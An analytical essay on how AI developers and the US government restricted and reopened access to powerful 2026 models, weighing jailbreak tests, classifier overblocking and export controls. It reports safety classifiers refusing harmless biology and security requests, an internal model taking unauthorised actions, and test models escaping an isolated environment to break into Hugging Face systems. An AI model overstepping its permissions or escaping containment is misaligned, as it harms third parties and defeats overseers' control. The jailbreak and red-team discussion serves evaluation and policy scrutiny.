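Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. The model was broadly better than the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic was particularly worried about its ability to find and exploit flaws in existing software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and test results. Anthropic had never before published one for a model it was not selling. The card described the danger in detail, but few outsiders could check the description because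 most had no access to the model.

The selected organisations joined Project Glasswing, which gave defenders time to repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. In early June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations, bringing the total to around 200 in more than 15 countries. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, and that Samsung and NATO were reportedly among them.

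Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. In an explanation that software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the company said it hoped to offer models of the same class widely, but first had to make progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs." It planned to introduce and refine new safeguards with an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk. Willison found the danger credible and thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

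Trying the safeguards on a weaker model first was a good plan, since a failure there would do less damage. But "progress" is not a result anyone can check. The restriction was meant to give defenders time to fix flaws and Anthropic time to build safeguards, but the stated condition for wider release covered only the safeguards.

Glasswing could not provide much evidence about the safeguards either. Vetted security teams have no reason to disguise an attack as ordinary work, so a good record among them doesn't show that a classifier would stop a disguised attack.

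### The launch of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, which had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). When a classifier blocked a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the system notified the user.

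Anthropic calls this a fallback. It is less frustrating than a refusal, but a blocked user still gets help from a capable model. The protection therefore depends on how much weaker the second model is, as well as on how accurate the classifier is.

The new model was about as capable as Mythos Preview or somewhat more so, which means that Anthropic could not argue that the danger had turned out to be small. It relied entirely on the safeguards, which Anthropic described in its launch post as "now robust enough for a general release." SC Media reported that the company had trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges about hacking and on attacks that its automated red-teamers had generated. The launch post described several tests of the cyber safeguards:

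| Test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard hacking evaluations | Fable 5 made no progress on any of them | Testers did not try to evade the safeguards |
| Single harmful requests, sent by an outside partner | Fable 5 complied with none, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques | Real attackers can spread a task over many messages and invent new techniques |
| An automated attacker with 400 turns, able to restart and rewind | Fable 5 resisted better than earlier public models | Most tasks were simple and unlike real attacks |
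| A bug bounty for outsiders | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | The result depends on who took part |
| Outside red teams | No universal jailbreak on long tasks | The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one |

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak is the most serious kind because it lets the user work as if the safeguards were not there.

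The bounty showed that a skilled person could not defeat the safeguards in a day or two, but a determined team might still do so in a week. If hunters found universal jailbreaks at random and at a constant rate, the highest rate compatible with finding none in 1,000 hours would be about 3 per 1,000 hours, by the same calculation as for tests without failures. That is one jailbreak every 333 hours. Ten people working full time would put in that many hours in less than a week, and a criminal group or an intelligence agency could easily afford to employ them.

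Better attackers would also need less time than the average bounty hunter. The AI Security Institute made its progress in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. The institute's result is the most informative in the table, because it came from the testers who most resembled a well-funded attacker, and it was the least favourable to Anthropic.

The automated test included a model, Opus 4.6, that had no safeguards blocking hacking requests, so readers could see how well the same attacker did against an unprotected model. Kaur recommended this kind of reference test, and Anthropic's account of the bounty did not include one.

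Anthropic acknowledged that it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them so slow and costly to find that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. It therefore began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, which helps it spot attacks spread over many separate requests. The argument for release thus depended on detection as much as on blocking, but the launch post contained no figures on how quickly Anthropic notices a successful jailbreak or how much an attacker could do in the meantime.

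Despite these gaps, the launch post addressed the right question for cybersecurity, which is whether the safeguards stop harmful requests. Most of the tests measured this, and several included people or programs trying to get around the safeguards. The version without cyber safeguards is still restricted. US export controls interrupted access to both versions later in June, and when Anthropic introduced the next version, Mythos 5.1, it again limited access to a small set of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

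### Complaints about false positives

Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers too strict, and it warned at launch that they would sometimes block harmless requests. In biology and chemistry, they blocked most requests of any kind. The company said it did this because well-funded groups might seek help with dangerous biological research and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at a step in designing gene therapies.

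Users soon found examples of overblocking. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of the AI safety group FAR.AI recounted asking Fable 5 how brewers ferment sake. The system passed the question to Opus because it counted as biology. A more serious complaint came from a security practitioner, who told SecurityBrief that terms central to routine defensive work, such as "impact analysis" and "CVEs" (catalogue entries for publicly known flaws), often triggered a fallback.

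Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. The same practitioner wrote that the company had reported a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, which is a different statistic because some fallbacks are correct and a session can contain many requests. The session figure also provides little information about the people most affected. If 4% of sessions concerned security or biology and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, 96% of all sessions would still run without a fallback. The figure is therefore compatible with both Anthropic's view that most users would notice no difference and the practitioner's experience that the model was hard to use for security work.

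Overblocking also reduces safety, though less than a successful attack does. A security team that can't ask about known flaws will repair them more slowly, or may switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

### The August change to the biology safeguards

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a narrower one. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewrote the classifier's "constitution" (the rules that separate allowed from blocked content), and retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

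People could now ask Fable 5 to explain laboratory results or symptoms, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* described the change as shifting the boundary of the restrictions rather than removing them.

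The 85% figure shows that the classifier blocks fewer requests, but not which ones. Let *h* be the share of biology requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake. Then:

share of requests that fall back = *h* × *d* + (1 − *h*) × *f*

Harmful requests are presumably rare, so *h* is tiny and the total depends almost entirely on *f*. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 biology requests are harmful and that the original classifier blocked all 100,000. After an 85% reduction, the new classifier blocks 15,000. Those 15,000 could include all 100 harmful requests, 50 of them, or none, and the reduction would still be 85%.

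As evidence about harmful requests, Anthropic said only that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research that someone could misuse. The announcement gave no detection rate for either classifier, so "generally" could mean 90% of the time or 99.9%. It also did not include results from any attempt to jailbreak the new classifier.

This omission matters more in biology than it would have in cybersecurity. The launch post reported its jailbreak tests under cybersecurity, and in biology it relied mainly on how much the classifier blocked. That was reasonable at the time. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, but this does little to get past a classifier that blocks ordinary research too. A narrower classifier has to tell the two apart, so its safety depends on its accuracy, and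 Anthropic published no figures for that.

Anthropic could have filled the gap without helping attackers by running both classifiers on the same hidden set of harmful requests, some of them disguised, and publishing the two detection rates. Neither rate would reveal which requests get through. Anthropic already had a reason to make this comparison, since it has promised not to let these classifiers become less robust.

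The decision was probably sound, because the content that Anthropic unblocked, such as explanations of blood tests, is far from weapons work, and the most sensitive fields stayed blocked. But readers have to infer this from the list of topics. Anthropic also relaxes the restriction a little each time it upgrades the fallback model, even if the classifier stays the same, and this is easy to overlook. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 in June and to Opus 5 in August. Anthropic calls Opus 5 a step change for that tier of models but maintains that it can't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 can.

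Anthropic defended the sequence as a whole, writing that everyone would have waited weeks or months longer if it had held Fable 5 back until the biology classifier was precise. Instead it opened the model one subject at a time, and most of the delay fell on biologists. They are getting access through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers approved professionals Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards.

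### Finding flaws but not exploiting them

The cybersecurity safeguards were harder to narrow. Gleave pointed out that a developer can keep a wide safety margin in biology, where few customers notice, but not in programming. Writing a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence on a computer, is similar to writing an ordinary operating system driver, and AI developers earn much of their revenue from coding.

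Anthropic's explanation of Fable 5's safeguards listed the security tasks that the company considered both useful and high-risk. These included penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), bug bounty work, and developing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. Because only context distinguishes legitimate from criminal use, Anthropic expected to block these tasks "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors."

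This is a better exit criterion than "robust enough" because it specifies what is missing, which is a way for the company to check who is asking. A more accurate classifier would not satisfy it, because a penetration tester and a criminal may send exactly the same request.

Fable 5.1, a later version, relaxed part of the restriction. Users could have the model look for flaws in software but still could not have it develop exploits. The distinction makes sense for defenders, who have to find a flaw before they can fix it but can often fix it without a working exploit. Defenders would still like to have exploits, because showing that a flaw can be exploited helps a busy team decide which flaws to fix first.

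Letting Fable 5.1 search for flaws but not write exploits hinders attackers only if they can't build the exploits elsewhere. Someone who used it to find an unknown flaw could probably give the details to an open model such as GLM-5.3, which Ament and colleagues used to build working attacks. As open models improve, the block on exploits therefore becomes less valuable and permission to search for flaws becomes more dangerous, even if Anthropic's classifier works perfectly.

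A rule about which tasks are allowed is also not evidence that the classifier enforces it. Anthropic's launch tests could provide that evidence if Anthropic interpreted the results differently. One test awards a fifth of the maximum score for making a program crash and the full score for taking control of it. At launch, Fable 5 was supposed to score zero throughout. Under the new rule, it should earn the lower scores, which reflect finding a flaw, but never the top one. To show that the block on exploits still holds, Anthropic would need to publish the results for each level separately, including results from testers who tried to get around the block by requesting an exploit in harmless-looking pieces. A drop in blocked security requests would show that the new version is more convenient, but not that it still blocks exploits.

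### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and withheld it from the public "for now" over safety concerns, AFP reported. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the first users came from Google's Fairwind Program. The programme resembles Project Glasswing, which Google joined as a launch partner. Fairwind's members are trusted cloud customers, government agencies and security companies, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says the aim is to give defenders such as hospitals and telecoms companies an advantage before new threats arrive.

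Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that these users received Argon without its cyber safeguards. Google's example of what defenders could gain was a critical flaw that the model had found in software used by hospitals worldwide. The example also supports the restriction, because an attacker with the model might have found the flaw first.

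Google meant the restriction to be short. Its original announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), described the model as "rolling out soon". *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would get access next, but that Google had not confirmed a date for general release. A schedule of this kind sets the order in which customers get access, and a model can move through it without passing any test.

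On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post that access to Argon had been extended to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The consumers who got access were subscribers to the AI Pro and Ultra plans, who could use it in the Gemini app and Google Search (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*).

Google presented its safety evidence for Argon at about the time of the wider release. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's approach on the day of that release, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the same date for the latest version of Argon's card. Outsiders therefore had little opportunity to question the evidence before Google widened access.

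Google's evidence was at least of the right kind. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses the coverage of the misuse safeguards separately from their resistance to jailbreaks, for both cybersecurity and chemical and biological harm. It also addresses independent outside testing and the possibility that the model deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test. Anthropic's August announcement discussed none of these subjects in detail.

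The report assesses resistance to chemical and biological jailbreaks under a single heading. FAR.AI's comparison of AI developers, however, found Gemini models notably robust against biological misuse but much weaker against chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive misuse. That finding may not apply to Argon, but if it does, an average over chemistry and biology would overstate the strength of the safeguards in chemistry.

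The benefit of the 13-day delay is less clear. If Google wanted to give defenders a head start, two weeks is very little time to find flaws, write fixes and get users to install them, though Fairwind members could keep using the version without cyber safeguards afterwards. If Google was waiting for better safeguards, the useful evidence would be a test that the safeguards failed in September and passed in October. A report on only the finished system can show that Argon was safe enough to release on 13 October, but not that it had been less safe on 30 September.

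## The US export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic and Google decided for themselves when to widen access to Mythos and Argon. In June 2026, however, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, the version without cyber safeguards that only vetted organisations could use. The government lifted the controls 18 days later. The episode tested whether a government that restricts a model on short notice can explain what would end the restriction.

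### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI ten days before the controls. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, chosen jointly by the government and the developer, received it. The order did not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

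When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, the government therefore had a plan for assessing dangerous models but no finished threshold or procedure. Officials had told Anthropic the launch would be the first test of the new order, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

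### From the Amazon report to the worldwide shutdown

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, after its researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon reported that the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies also contacted officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

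Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that it got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take down both versions, with no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" in the United States, including its own foreign employees. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg article republished by News Times, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

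Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Export control experts told Reuters that the law might not apply, because customers use these models remotely and Anthropic does not export them. Anthropic complied and began negotiating.

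### The government's case for acting

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak. According to Fortune (2026), he said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" (IAPP). A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

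The argument for a quick intervention was stronger than Anthropic's supporters admitted. The company had withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and Fable 5 used the same model as Mythos 5. If the safeguards failed, a great many people would have access to that ability. Suspending the service for a few days while experts studied the report would have been a reasonable precaution, especially since a jailbreak can spread quickly once people know about it.

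The government could also explain why it had singled out Anthropic. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. That model was still on sale, but an official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar set by Mythos. This distinction is sound because the danger of a jailbreak depends on what the model can do.

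A rule based on nationality was a strange response to weak safeguards, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The rule did fit the risk that Lutnick named in his letter, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. But he gave no evidence for it, and Anthropic already prohibited access from China. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak (Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

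The case for restricting Mythos 5 was even weaker. Finding a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards gave no new information about Mythos 5, a version that had no such safeguards and was already limited to vetted organisations. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had built it for.

### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic's main defence was that other models could achieve the reported results. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests of other models on the same tasks. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

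Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had obtained help that every AI model should give defenders.

Anthropic did not describe how it ran the comparison, which leaves some doubt about it, because a model can find a flaw more easily if testers already know where it is and allow many attempts. The doubt is fairly small because Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known, so Fable 5 had not discovered anything new either.

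Anthropic's comparison shows that the results the Amazon researchers got from the model were ordinary, but not what they could have got. According to FOX Business, officials claimed that the bypass gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Both could be true if the researchers had stopped after a few easy tasks.

Anthropic or the government could have settled this by choosing hard tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't, then trying them on Fable 5 with the reported technique. If Fable 5 had done about as well as Mythos 5, the officials would have been right to worry. If it had done no better than Opus 4.8, Anthropic would have been right to say that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". Neither Anthropic nor the government published results from such a test.

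### A block rate for one technique

Anthropic also trained a new safety classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. Anthropic wrote that the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The figure is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem. It is poor evidence about Fable 5's resistance to jailbreaks in general, because an attacker who finds one method blocked will try another. Suppose there are five techniques, each of which works 20% of the time, and an attacker tries each of them once:

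- Before the fix, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.
- If the fix cuts one technique to 1% and leaves the others alone, the chance is 1 − (0.8⁴ × 0.99) ≈ 59%.
- If the fix also cuts the other four to 5%, the chance is 1 − (0.95⁴ × 0.99) ≈ 19%.

The block rate for the first technique is 99% in both of the last two cases. Most of the difference in safety between them comes from the other four techniques, for which Anthropic gave no figures. The new classifier may well have helped against some of these, since Anthropic trained it to recognise a kind of behaviour and not just one wording. Testers could check this by trying to elicit the same behaviour with new methods. Anthropic also didn't report the number of trials or the block rate before the fix, so readers can't tell how precise the 99% is or how much the classifier improved the block rate.

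Anthropic warned that the improvement would also make the classifier flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it did not estimate how many more.

The new classifier is a weak reason for lifting the controls, whichever side was right about the danger. If Anthropic was right that the technique allowed only routine defensive work, blocking it made Fable 5 more annoying to use and hardly any safer. If officials were right that it gave users access to the abilities of Mythos, they needed to know whether other techniques could do the same, and a block rate for one technique does not measure that.

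Broader evidence came from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong." Only Anthropic, the company with the most to gain from that verdict, has reported it publicly. The reported verdict does not include a success rate, how long CAISI tested the safeguards, or a comparison with another model.

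It is also awkward for the government. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, that is hard to reconcile with an emergency order issued because they had failed. CAISI may have meant that they were strong compared with those on other models, which would be compatible with thinking them too weak for a model this capable. A published assessment could have clarified what CAISI meant.

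### How the controls ended

Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once the company had addressed the government's security concerns, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg (Fortune (2026)). This was the only condition for lifting the controls that was reported while they were in force. Only the people with the concerns could know whether Anthropic had met it. Safety frameworks that let work resume when safeguards are "sufficient" have the same defect.

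Commerce then removed the controls in two steps:

| Date | Who could have the models | Reason Commerce gave |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | No foreign person without a licence | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 for listed organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees | "Significant progress" and appropriate safeguards |
| 30 June | Anyone Anthropic chose, for both models | A new evaluation of the risk of diversion, and Anthropic's commitments |

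*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the first step restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Mythos 5, which lacks cyber safeguards, therefore returned before Fable 5, which has them. That order makes sense if the government trusted the listed users more than it trusted any classifier, which was also Anthropic's reasoning when it originally limited Mythos 5.

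Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters, he listed three commitments from Anthropic (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*):

1. to detect and address security risks proactively
2. to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
3. to report malicious activity to the government

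None of these is a test result, and a company could satisfy all three while its safeguards got worse. The first describes what Anthropic already claimed to do. All three also do little about the danger named in the original letter. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy Commerce, particularly on access by foreign nationals. Once the controls ended, foreign customers could use Fable 5 much as before, except for one additional classifier.

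Commerce also reserved the right to restore the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments." *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, quotes this passage and objects that the letter set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The power to restore a restriction is valuable when the evidence for lifting it is incomplete. But "circumstances" could mean a newly discovered universal jailbreak or a political quarrel, and a customer planning to rely on Fable 5 had no way to estimate the chance of another shutdown.

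In its own, more specific account, Anthropic promised to give government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It also promised to share new safeguards after significant jailbreaks, provide its threat reports before publishing them, and set aside computing power for joint research. These promises should produce better evidence next time, but early testing would probably not have prevented this dispute, because the government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was.

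### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic proposed such a method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
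| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. Assessors add the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

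Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

Under this scale, the argument over Fable 5 would have been almost entirely about capability gain. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same work implies a score of zero on capability gain, and therefore a rating of CJS-0. The officials' belief that the technique gave users access to Mythos's abilities implies a high score. Using the scale would not have settled who was right, but both sides would have known which experiment to run.

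The moving baseline is a problem here too, because the same jailbreak gets a lower score as public models improve. If a government used only this scale, every new jailbreak could score low even as the total danger grew.

Who does the scoring also matters, because a developer has an interest in finding that its competitors' models can do the same thing. In the CNAS proposal, CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from several companies and judge its severity. The proposal's criteria are universality, depth, what the jailbreak unlocks and how widely people can obtain it. Depth, which Anthropic's four criteria do not measure separately, is whether the jailbreak still works over a long series of steps. It should count heavily because a real attack usually takes many steps.

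Neither proposal specifies the scores at which a government should restrict a model or lift the restriction. Anthropic promises to start preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe class, and CNAS recommends a stronger and faster response to higher risk. A government could use either scale to decide when to lift a restriction by requiring that no unfixed jailbreak score above a stated level, but it would have to choose that level before negotiating with the company.

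The scale can rate only reported jailbreaks. Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* calls it markedly more transparent than usual, because researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may tell other affected developers. But the programme does not pay researchers, and it excludes biological and chemical jailbreaks.

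### The limits on GPT-5.6

The US government also sought to limit access to an OpenAI model while Anthropic was still negotiating. Two White House offices, OSTP and the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to Quartz (2026). On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies. Altman had told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" (The Information). OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

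OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* argued that Sol, the most capable of the three GPT‑5.6 versions, was below the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working one by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It had also spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip searching for universal jailbreaks, but that figure does not show how well the safeguards held.

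The company cooperated because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It argued that the restriction kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

The limit ended after further CAISI testing and meetings with officials, during which OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on 7 July that the government had approved the release, and the model went on general release two days later. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official disputed that the government had given approval: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies."

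That may be legally correct, since the June order created no licence, but it is harder to believe as a description of what happened. A week earlier, Lutnick had announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". OpenAI had also just seen the government shut down a competitor's model. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

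The denial also left nobody responsible for explaining the decision. If the government never restricted GPT-5.6, it has no reason to publish the criteria for lifting a restriction or CAISI's findings. Accounts of the launch mention testing but give no results.

OpenAI reported that the government supported a wider launch of GPT-5.6 unless the extra testing raised concerns, so release was the expected outcome and testers had to find a reason to stop it. Anthropic, by contrast, had to persuade the government to let it resume. The GPT-5.6 approach limits delay, but its safety depends on whether testers have enough time and access to find a serious problem in less than two weeks.

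### Unpublished reasons and unexplained choices

Two days after the government imposed the controls on Anthropic, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked it to lift them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* put the number at over 100 and quoted their complaint that the shutdown had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Their claim went beyond the published evidence, since nobody had published a test of what else the bypass could unlock. But the government had withheld its own evidence, which made the claim hard to refute.

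Just Security pointed out that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. It wanted public guidance on the threat, the steps needed to remove it and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

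Keeping the details of a jailbreak secret is justified, because publishing them would help attackers. But officials could have disclosed how severe the problem was, what kind of test showed it and what result would end the controls without revealing how the bypass worked, so the need for secrecy did not justify withholding that information.

The lack of an explanation was especially damaging because the government and Anthropic were already in conflict. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this dispute had any connection with the export controls, and Amazon's report is a plausible independent cause. But without an explanation, outsiders could not rule out a political motive. Some European lawmakers called the shutdown proof that Washington had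 a "kill switch" for AI that their countries relied on.

The selection of trusted organisations was no clearer. Lutnick attached a list of approved users to his letter of 26 June, and the government approved OpenAI's first customers, but it published no criteria for either decision. The executive order doesn't contain any either. It states that the selected partners should promote secure innovation and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, but it doesn't set requirements for their own security or explain how an organisation can apply. A hospital or small software company that was not on a list could not find out what it lacked. Early access is also commercially valuable, which is another reason to publish the rules for granting it.

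Members of Congress from both parties questioned this approach. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but said the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*).

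The framework required by the executive order was supposed to replace these improvised decisions. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House announced it had met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that even which models it covered was unclear. Developers who have seen it may now know what the government requires before a restricted model can return, but their customers do not, and neither do the independent researchers who could check whether the requirements are adequate.

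## OpenAI's pauses of 2026 and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI stopped parts of its own work several times between the summer and October of 2026, and it published more about its reasons for restarting than the US government had about GPT-5.6. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the first case, which was over by July. OpenAI paused staff use of an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, after it took unauthorised actions. The company restored limited access after new safeguards did considerably better in a replay of some of the same situations.

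### The stops of July and August

In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each job before letting it resume.

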